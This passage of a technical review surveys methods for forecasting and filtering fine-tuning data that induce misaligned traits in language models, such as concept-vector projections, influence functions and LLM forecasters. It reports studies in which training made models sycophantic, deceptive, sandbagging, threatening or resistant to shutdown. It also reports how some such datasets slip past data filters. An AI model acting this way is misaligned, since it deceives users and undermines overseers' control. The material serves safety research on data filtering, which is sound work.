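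−η ∇φ · ∇ℓ(z) + (η²/2) ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H Σ ∇ℓ(z′), summed over the batch

H is the Hessian of φ, and η includes the division by the batch size. The first term is the TracIn score with its sign reversed. With only this term, each example has the same effect whatever else is in the batch, so its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out value. The second term captures interactions between examples and splits each interaction equally between the two involved.

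The earlier example used a model that predicts y as θx, with θ = 1, η = 0.05 and φ the squared error on x = 10, y = 20. Training once on x = 2, y = 4 changes φ by −64. If the update adds the gradients of two copies of this example, the first term for each copy is −80 and the second is 32, so each has a value of −48. The values sum to −96, the exact change in φ, which falls from 100 to 4. Each copy is credited with a smaller reduction than it would produce alone because their effects partly overlap.

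The first-order version takes almost no extra time, because it uses the same shortcut as GREATS. The second-order version roughly doubles the training time. For single updates of GPT-2, the first-order approximation of the change in loss was generally within 10% of the true change, and the second-order approximation was within 4%.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection that others had already cleaned. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, meaning that they made the model worse on validation data. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer updates. Filtering by first-order values gave about the same reduction, so the interaction term did little to improve the filter. The reduction doesn't account for the first training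 run, which produced the values.

That term covers only examples that share a batch, because the method takes the model's parameters at the start of each update as given. If A and B are complementary and B is used 500 updates after A, B gets nearly all the credit. With batches of 128 drawn at random from the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, two particular examples would share a batch about once in 7,400 passes through the data. In-Run Data Shapley is therefore much closer to TracIn than to the Shapley value of a whole training run.

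The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between Data Shapley values estimated by retraining with plain gradient descent and those estimated by retraining with Adam. The paper also derives a version for Adam that matched measured marginal effects with a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. According to Deng and colleagues, using a formula for the wrong optimiser accounts for a larger share of the total error when the learning rate is low and towards the end of training.

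### Whether high-ranking examples make a good dataset

Researchers often select data by keeping the examples with the best Shapley values, but a fair division of credit does not necessarily identify the best subset. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that without assumptions about v, no procedure that uses only the Shapley values can reliably tell which of two datasets is better. In the worst case, such a procedure does no better than a coin flip, because its accuracy when the first dataset is better and its accuracy when the second is better add up to at most 1. The same holds for leave-one-out values.

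The proof works because Shapley values discard most of the information in v. For 20 examples, v consists of more than a million numbers, one for each non-empty subset, but there are only 20 Shapley values. Many different versions of v therefore produce the same Shapley values, as the redundant and complementary cases do.

Wang, Yang and colleagues give an example with three data owners. In the first scenario, each owner holds a different third of the knowledge the model needs. In the second, owners 1 and 2 hold the same two thirds and owner 3 holds the rest. Each owner's value is 1/3 in both scenarios, even though combining the data of owners 1 and 3 gives an accuracy of 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second.

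Real training does not produce arbitrary versions of v, and the same paper identifies two conditions under which the ranking works. The first is that the data divide into clean and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse. Keeping as many top-ranked examples as there are clean ones is then optimal. The second is that v has the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), summed over the examples in S

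where wᵢ is a fixed weight for each example and f never decreases. The top-ranked examples are then the best choice for any number kept.

The redundant and complementary pairs both have this form. If A and B each have a weight of 1, f jumps from 0 to 1 when the total weight reaches 1 in the redundant case and 2 in the complementary case. Shapley values can therefore rank the examples correctly without showing how many a filter has to remove. To find that number, a developer has to learn the shape of f by training on some subsets.

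Experiments with logistic regression fit the theory. On clean datasets, subsets of the highest-valued examples were about as good as random subsets. When many labels were wrong, the highest-valued subsets came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random ones. These results are encouraging for data that contain plainly harmful examples. They are less encouraging for examples that teach a useful skill along with a misaligned lesson, as in emergent misalignment, because such examples are better than a clean example on one measure and worse on another.

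Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, attribute much of the failure to adding up an example's effects on too many tasks in a single value. Two examples can have equal values even though one helps with the first half of a test and the other with the second half. Choosing by total value can then fill the dataset with examples that all help with the same half. A training example's effect on a single test question is usually more consistent, in that it either never turns a right answer into a wrong one or never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

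Their method, NASH, therefore keeps a separate Shapley value sᵢ(q) for each test question q and chooses the subset M that maximises

Σ −exp(−λ Σ sᵢ(q)), with the inner sum over M and the outer sum over all questions

The constant λ controls how quickly further credit on a question loses value, so examples that help with neglected questions count for more. NASH adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the objective most. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, which included fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to classify text, it beat both random selection and ordinary Shapley ranking at every dataset size. These experiments all selected data to improve performance. A safety filter would have the opposite task of keeping the total for every harmful question low, which they did not test.

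### Forecasting the effect of a group

The simplest forecast for a whole group of examples adds up the influence scores of its members. For the earlier learner that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 3, the influence function forecasts a rise of 4/3 from adding one 6, so the forecast for adding three 6s is a rise of 4. The mean actually rises by 2, from 2 to 4. If the learner starts with all six numbers, the forecast for removing the three 6s is a fall of 1, but the mean actually falls by 2. The sum overestimates the effect of adding the group and underestimates the effect of removing it.

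Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found this pattern in real data. They removed 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained a logistic regression each time. They formed most of the groups from similar or influential examples to make the forecasts as hard as possible. The forecast sizes of the effects were often far off, but the forecast and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The ranking may be enough for a filter that only has to decide which of several data sources to drop.

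Summed influence does not always rank groups well. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets in which it had little relation to a more accurate estimate of the group's effect, and sometimes had the opposite sign. They left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that a summed score can hide differences between the members of a group.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested neural networks as well, using groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between summed influence and retraining was high on some datasets and close to zero on others. They improve the forecast by adding a term for each pair of examples:

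κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H uⱼ

Here uᵢ is the influence function's estimate of how example i shifts the parameters, without its sign and the factor of 1/N, and H is again the Hessian of φ. When φ is a loss that training should lower, a positive κ means the two examples are redundant and a negative κ means they help each other. The term also detects the pair that gradients missed when φ was θ₁θ₂, because the Hessian of φ links the two parameters even where the gradient of φ is zero. The corrected forecast had the highest correlation with retraining in all six settings tested, up to 0.67 higher than that of summed influence.

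They then selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average over seven tasks including GSM8K:

| Selection method | GSM8K | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| Influence with pair terms | 52.7 | 66.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random. Adding pair terms, which penalise candidates similar to those already selected, made the selection better than random. Heo and colleagues keep the computation manageable by maintaining a running total for the selected examples instead of listing every pair. But pair terms cannot represent a behaviour that appears only when three or more particular examples are present together.

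## Forecasts from the model's internal activations

An admission filter can also forecast an example's effect on the learner without gradients or retraining, by using the learner's activations on that example. Activations are the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token. They reflect a text's tone and intent as well as its words. Computing them takes only a forward pass, which is roughly a third of the computation in a training step.

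### Extracting a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one from a short description of the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps:

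1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. They used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction.
3. Have another language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail.
4. At one chosen layer, average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind.
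5. Subtract one average from the other.

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average for answers that do not. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subject of the questions.

Researchers then check the vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text. When Anthropic steered two open models with the vector for evil, the models began to describe unethical acts, and the vector for hallucination made them invent facts. The direction therefore causally influences the behaviour.

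The vector must be available before the training run whose data it will filter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction). The study tested only steering, so it is unknown whether an early vector would also rank training examples well.

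### Projection difference

The simplest way to score an example is to project its answer onto the vector by taking the dot product of v with the answer's average activations. But some prompts produce high projections regardless of the answer. If a user asks for a villain's speech, the learner's own answer will also score high on evil, so training on a similar speech would teach it little.

Anthropic therefore uses the projection difference, which compares the training answer with what the learner would have written:

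PD(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the learner's own answer, and a(x, y) is the average of the activations over an answer. The forecast for a whole dataset is the average over its examples.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers and v = (1, 0). The villain's speech has activations (5, 2) and the learner's own version has (4, 3), so the speech's plain projection is 5 and its projection difference is 1. An answer to a question about savings has activations (3, 1) and the learner's own answer has (0, 1), so both scores are 3. A filter using plain projection would reject the speech first, while one using projection difference would reject the savings answer first.

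Anthropic tested the forecasts on datasets built to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. One dataset, made up of wrong answers to school mathematics problems, unexpectedly induced all three traits. Projections computed before training predicted well which datasets would induce which traits.

To test the method on individual examples, Anthropic used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. It trained separate models on the examples with the highest projection differences, the lowest, and a random selection. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random examples, and models trained on the lowest-scoring ones typically showed less. The pattern held after a language model had removed every example that openly displayed the trait, so the score picked up something that the language model's reading had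 missed. For instance, requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination. The test shows that the two ends of the ranking differ, but not that any single score is accurate, because each model trained on many examples.

### From influence functions to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference can be derived from the influence functions described earlier by making several simplifications. They start with the influence of a candidate z on a behaviour measure φ, which is −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), and choose φ to be the concept activation on a test question, v · aₜ. They call the result Concept Influence.

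The next steps use the chain rule to write both gradients in terms of activations. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian at the test question, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each parameter, and let J_z be the corresponding matrix for the candidate. Let g be the gradient of the candidate's loss with respect to its activations. Then ∇φ = Jₜᵀv and ∇ℓ(z) = J_zᵀg. The table keeps the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out.

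| Step | Resulting score | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the test loss with v · aₜ | −∇(v · aₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z) | Any part of the behaviour that v does not capture |
| Set the Hessian H to the identity | −vᵀ Jₜ J_zᵀ g | The resistance of the other training examples |
| Set Jₜ J_zᵀ to the identity | −v · g | How learning from the candidate carries over to the test question |
| Replace −g with a difference in activations | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | The actual pull of the loss on the activations |
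| Leave out the learner's own answer | v · a(x, y) | What the learner would have written anyway |

The third step discards the most information. The matrix Jₜ J_zᵀ describes how an update that shifts the activations on one text also shifts them on another. Setting it to the identity assumes that every shift carries over in full to every other prompt, so the score no longer depends on the test question. A filter for emergent misalignment needs to forecast this carry-over.

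Replacing −g with a difference in activations rests on the informal argument that lowering the loss should move the activations from those of the learner's own answer towards those of the training answer. The two quantities agree in one important case, since both average to zero over answers that the learner itself would write.

The simplifications make scoring faster. On the same 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, Concept Influence 1,170, projection difference 142 and the plain dot product 57. The figures for the two gradient methods, influence functions and Concept Influence, leave out the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian. At these rates, scoring the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 would take about 300 hours with influence functions, 37 with projection difference and 15 with the dot product. Projection difference takes longer than the dot product mostly because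 it requires generating the learner's own answers.

The fast methods also work on the model before it trains on the data, whereas Kowal and colleagues computed the gradient scores on a model that had already trained on it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses plain projection in this way. It applies a sycophancy vector to the datasets from every stage of a model's training to find which stage might be responsible for the sycophancy.

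Kowal and colleagues also compared the methods' rankings. The three methods that use v mostly produced rankings more similar to each other than the two projections' rankings were to those from influence functions. Concept Influence uses the same gradients and curvature as influence functions, yet their rankings had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so the choice of behaviour measure affected the ranking a great deal. When the researchers retrained models on filtered data, the projections did worst where the training data were far from the test questions, as with mathematical mistakes, which is consistent with what the third step discards.

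### Adding the data's activations to the forward pass

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a concept vector. They summarise a dataset by its average activations, add these to the untrained model's own activations, and watch how it behaves. For each layer, they take the activations at the last token of every example and average them over the n examples:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

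While the model answers a test question, they replace its activations a at each layer with

ã = a + αh

The coefficient α sets the strength of the addition. The forecast is the share of the resulting answers that show the unwanted behaviour, which researchers can compare directly with the rate after training. The procedure needs test questions but no contrasting answers.

Four datasets followed the approach of subliminal learning. Each was meant to give a model a preference for one target: pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had screened out any example that seemed related to the target. Four more datasets tested safety. Two contained harmless instructions, one with discussion of safety and one without. Of the other two, one contained secure code and the other insecure code. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model.

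| Behaviour and training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Prefers New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Prefers Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Prefers the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions with safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions without safety topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
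| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data found any sign of the four preferences, so the panda and UK forecasts are impressive. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Ordinary data without the planted preference also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general removed this preference. Adding the data's average activations did not predict this effect.

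The paper tries values of α from 0 to 8 and reports the best result, which makes the successes less convincing. For the two instruction datasets, where it also lists the results by α, the reported forecast is the highest rate. A forecast chosen this way can never fall below the rate before training, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. It would predict the direction correctly for any dataset that makes the behaviour more common.

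The safety forecasts also ranked the four datasets badly. They were highest for the instructions without safety topics and lowest for insecure code, but training on secure code produced the most unsafe answers. A developer who used the forecasts to choose one dataset to reject would have chosen the wrong one.

The method takes about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for fine-tuning. As few as four examples were enough to forecast a rise in the preference for Reagan, from 9.4% to 15.6%, because every example in the dataset carried the preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data or try to score single examples, so the method can so far only help decide whether to accept or reject a whole dataset. They also cannot strengthen the signal by raising α much further, because values of 3 or more tended to make the model write nonsense.

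They also looked for the preference in the activations by translating each layer's activations into token probabilities and comparing the New York data with ordinary data. The two were alike at the start of an example, but further into the text the activations on the New York data gave a steadily higher probability to the city's name, though no example mentioned it.

### Finding out what preference data will teach

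Both approaches require someone to decide which behaviour to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead search a dataset for any behaviour a model is likely to learn from it. They study preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these pairs by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

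Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large collection. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as refusals or religious texts. Nobody has to name them beforehand. The search works as follows:

1. Group features that tend to be active together.
2. Group the preference pairs by the features that appear in either answer, so that each group covers one kind of topic.
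3. For each pair and each group of features, subtract how often the features appear in the rejected answer from how often they appear in the chosen one.
4. Compare the average difference within a group of pairs with the average over all other pairs.
5. Keep the results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

The comparison in the fourth step matters because chosen answers may be longer in general and so contain more of almost every feature.

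Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, the preference data of Olmo 3, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it with DPO. The predicted changes in features accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes in the model's answers after training. A second version of the search, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. Both figures come from answers to Dolci's own prompts, so they are weak evidence that the method can predict behaviour that spreads to unrelated questions.

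The search found several behaviours that Dolci's developers presumably did not want to teach. Some pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse harmful requests less often on standard tests after DPO. Other pairs taught it to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, and recognise which benchmark a question came from.

### Changing the lesson instead of refusing the example

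Knowing which concept a dataset rewards gives a developer more options than dropping examples. Bhalla and colleagues start from the known solution for training a model π₀ to maximise a reward r while staying close to its original behaviour:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀. If the reward partly reflects an unwanted concept, a developer can subtract that part directly through reward shaping. The new reward is r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction.

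Three other methods have the same goal. Data filtering removes the examples or tokens that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the model can learn to show the trait on request instead of by default. Steering during training adds the concept vector to the activations, which supplies the shift that the model would otherwise learn from the data. Anthropic found that this steering limited unwanted traits with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge.

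Bhalla and colleagues first planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data. All four methods reduced them, but removing tokens was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer. On the real Dolci data, the results depended on how distinct the target concept was from others. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emojis. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the target.

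Reward shaping worked best for restoring refusals. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Steering on the chosen answers did poorly, possibly because the model learned to work around it, but steering on the rejected answers did better.

Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to remove. The best method lowered the average for all four targeted behaviours, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links. The model kept producing questionable fan fiction even after the matching preference pairs were filtered out. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples, which suggests that DPO was amplifying something the model had already learned. A filter that inspects only the current dataset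 would not detect those earlier examples.

### What the readings miss

Concept vectors detect only the traits that someone has thought to extract, and even a relevant trait can fail to predict the harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false versions of recent events. For each of 12 facts, they made two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. They generated the first by telling the model to state the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which that outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training.

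The first dataset caused more misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers had projected both datasets onto eight concept vectors, including evil, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Both false datasets scored higher than matching datasets with the true fact, so the vectors did detect the falsehood. But the two false datasets had similar scores on every trait, so the projections didn't indicate which would cause more misaligned answers.

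The projections tracked the amount of harm better when the data varied only in how wrong they were. For answers to mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports questions, the projections on dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose as the answers became more wrong. Misalignment after training rose too, from 4% to over 60% of answers in the case of mathematics. Within each subject, the untrained model's disbelief in the answers also predicted later misalignment well, with a correlation above 0.8 on one set of test questions. That measure cannot separate the two versions of a false event either, because the untrained model disbelieves the same fact in both. How far the model came to believe the falsehood during training did distinguish them.

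All these methods also require access to the learner's activations. A company has this access for its own models, but its customers and outside auditors usually do not. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service would have to use an open model as a proxy.

A deeper problem is that reading a model's activations doesn't simulate a weight update. Each layer of a typical language model adds its output F(x) to its input x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a layer changes F but not the x term, whereas steering shifts the whole sum x + F(x). The two can therefore produce different functions, so adding a dataset's average activations to a model may not have the same effect as training on it.

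A projection also doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. It gives the same forecast for a short run as for a long one, even though Schreiber and Goldstein avoided significant misalignment by stopping early. Once the Jacobians are dropped, it also gives the same forecast for every test question, which may discard a lot of useful information. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) predicted detailed alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from the activations on the test questions alone, recorded before the fine-tuning began.

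## Forecasts by language models that read the data

A language model can read the training data as text, along with a description of the learner and the definition of a failure such as sycophancy, and estimate the probability that training will make the failure more common. It does not need the learner's activations, so it can also make forecasts for closed models. The most extensive test of this approach is *Alignment Forecasting*, in which Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, a forecaster and a filter.

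### Turning training runs into forecasting questions

Each case in the benchmark combines a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure. The more than 5,000 cases cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including deception, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

Ten of the datasets each target one failure in one subject. In one dataset, an assistant praises bad business ideas. In another, a tutor pads essays with keywords from the marking scheme. The researchers kept only answers that a monitoring model did not flag as unsafe. Six more datasets contain verified answers to factual questions and serve as controls. The other 16 are samples of two public chat collections, UltraChat and the fine-tuning part of Dolci. The researchers added flawed examples to ten of these samples, at shares of 10% to 50%.

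To measure a failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each, and had the model answer every question 20 times before and after training. They count the failure as "emerged" if the rate of misaligned answers passes two tests:

1. The rise is consistent across the 200 questions, according to a paired significance test (p < 0.05).
2. The average rise exceeds a threshold, τ = μ + Kσ.

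Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's changes after training on the six control datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that at most 5% of harmless training runs would pass. They added the threshold because a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant with 200 questions but too small to matter.

Developers usually need forecasts for a new model that is stronger than any they have tested. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted their forecaster to outcomes from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They also held out nine datasets, so every test case involves a model and a dataset that were not used for fitting. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%. The test cases come from only 27 training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than 426 separate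 runs would.

### Scoring a forecast

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a forecaster ranks the cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A forecaster that gave 2% to every case in which the failure emerged and 1% to every other case would also score 1, although its probabilities would be far too low.

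The Brier score measures how accurate the forecast probabilities are. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 22% for every one of these test cases would score 0.173.

### Combining four signals

Chen and colleagues' forecaster splits the task into four signals, all available before the learner trains on the data:

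- **α, the base rate.** How often this failure emerged in the training runs used to fit the forecaster.
- **γ, coherence.** GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any problematic patterns. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some examples, then scores from 0 to 100 how coherently and deliberately the data push towards the failure. The forecaster averages five such scores.
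- **B, breadth.** The dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failures.
- **b, susceptibility.** How often the learner already chooses the misaligned answers before training.

A logistic regression turns these signals into a probability. With each signal rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fitted formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

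If every signal is average, s is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are each one standard deviation above average, s rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%.

The correlation between γ and B is 0.97, because a dataset tends to receive similar coherence scores for every failure. The regression can offset one signal against the other, so the negative weight on γ does not mean that coherent bad data are safer. Removing γ barely changed the results.

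| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Base rate α alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model, fine-tuned on the outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 |

Frontier models did poorly when the researchers showed them 100 training examples and asked for a probability, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Three of these models reached 0.72 to 0.76 when they also saw how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. With the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, but its probabilities were worse than a constant forecast of 22%.

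The combined forecaster's AUROC also depends on which models and datasets the researchers hold out. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across 200 random splits.

The base rate alone ranked the cases better than any directly prompted model, but it can't help choose between datasets because it gives them all the same forecast. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure, the base rate had an AUROC of 0.5, while the full forecaster scored 0.79. Most of the information a filter needs therefore comes from reading the data.

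The forecaster uses little information about how different learners would respond to the same dataset. Only b depends on the learner, and its effect was not statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for similarities between cases that share a dataset. Yet up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset. The forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general, so it would predict poorly on data like the insecure code, which misaligned some models and not others.

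### Effects common to most fine-tuning

A forecaster can also appear to understand a dataset when it has only learned what fine-tuning usually does. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, one trait at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. Training on some harmless traits had unwelcome effects. For example, training on cooperation made all three models comply more often with harmful requests.

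Claude Opus 5.5 forecast these changes from a description of the experiment, the test questions and the scoring rules. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.21 to 0.35 with the results, depending on which theory of generalisation it was instructed to use. A forecast that ignored the trained trait and averaged the changes from the same model's other training runs reached 0.58. A forecast based on the same training on the other two models reached 0.71. Both used measured outcomes, which Claude did not have, but they suggest that a developer who can do trial runs on other models should not rely on a language model's judgment alone.

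Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. In 86% of trials on 64 of these datasets, GPT-5.6 Sol named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Machine learning researchers did so in 63% of trials, and guessing would have succeeded in 50%.

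The 86% overstates forecasting skill because most of the datasets caused several behaviours, and naming any of them counted as correct. Resisting shutdown occurred with 67% of the datasets, so always giving that answer would have beaten the human experts. In 57% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol named the behaviour that the search had targeted, still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight. Larger models were not always better at the task.

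The same search shows how someone could evade this kind of filter. For 20% of the datasets in the whole collection, three GPT-5.6 models all failed to pick the targeted behaviour from the list of eight. Of these datasets, 53% still produced the behaviour in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tested, compared with 84% of the datasets whose behaviour the GPT-5.6 models identified.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in predicting changes in a model's values, the considerations that guide its answers to subjective questions. It ranks 265 values by how strongly a model favours each one when it conflicts with another. In Olmo 3, safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO.

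The researchers tried to predict such changes using the learner's gradients, its activations, and text embeddings from a separate model. For each method, they averaged a dataset's examples into one direction and measured how closely it aligned with the direction for each value. They predicted that the most closely aligned values would rise most.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels), an earlier version of the study, reported a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes in the model's values during DPO. But most of the change came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests. In the test, the strongest expression of some values, such as respect for intellectual property, is consistently a refusal. These values rise and fall together, so a method that detects only whether the data encourage refusal will seem to predict changes in many separate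 values.

To reduce the problem, the researchers wrote a second test with questions and model answers that avoid refusals. Changes in values were still somewhat correlated with refusal, which suggests that many of them are part of a broader tendency towards or away from safety. In the later version, the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggest that the approximations may be too simple.

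The study also found that text embeddings generally worked better than activations for supervised fine-tuning, but they could not predict how training on buggy code would weaken safety-related values. Activations predicted these changes moderately well.

### Models forecasting their own change

A model might know something about how training would change it that an outside reader couldn't learn from the data. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to forecast their own training outcomes, and the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Hunter and colleagues found a smaller gap. Models predicted the direction of their own changes correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5.

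Neither result is conclusive, because a model could have such knowledge and still forecast badly. Chen and colleagues' learners were weaker than the outside forecasters, and many of those forecasters also did little better than chance.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that separates the two explanations. They fine-tuned one model to predict facts about its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a question would be an even number, and a second model to predict the same kind of facts about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same evidence lacks. Llama 3 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. Before the fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common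 answer, so poor results from models without this training are weak evidence against privileged access.

Later evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same comparison to two models with about 8 billion parameters and found no advantage for self-prediction. Both studies tested predictions of a model's current behavior, not of how a future update would change it. A direct test would be to train a model on the outcomes of its own past fine-tuning runs, train an outside model on the same outcomes, and compare their forecasts for new data.

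### Filtering with the forecasts

Chen and colleagues turned their forecaster into an admission filter, which works in rounds:

1. Summarise the patterns in the current dataset.
2. Forecast the probability that each failure will emerge.
3. Stop if no forecast exceeds the baseline for harmless data.
4. Otherwise, give a language model the forecasts and the reasons for them, and have it drop the examples that show the flagged failures. Then return to the first step.

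The forecasts helped the language model find bad examples. In a mixture of 500 harmless examples, 250 sycophantic ones and 250 that showed sandbagging, it found 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecasts and 21% with them. Some of the gain came from the original prompt's poor description of sandbagging, since the model found 9% without forecasts when the prompt was worded more neutrally.

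The researchers then applied the forecast-based filter to 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and it dropped 244. All four models in the main comparison gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions after training on the remaining conversations than after training on the full set. For a fairer comparison, which used a slightly different group of models, the researchers also deleted 244 conversations at random. The table shows the added misalignment, which is the percentage-point rise in the rate of misaligned answers, averaged across 15 failures, with falls counted as zero.

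| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
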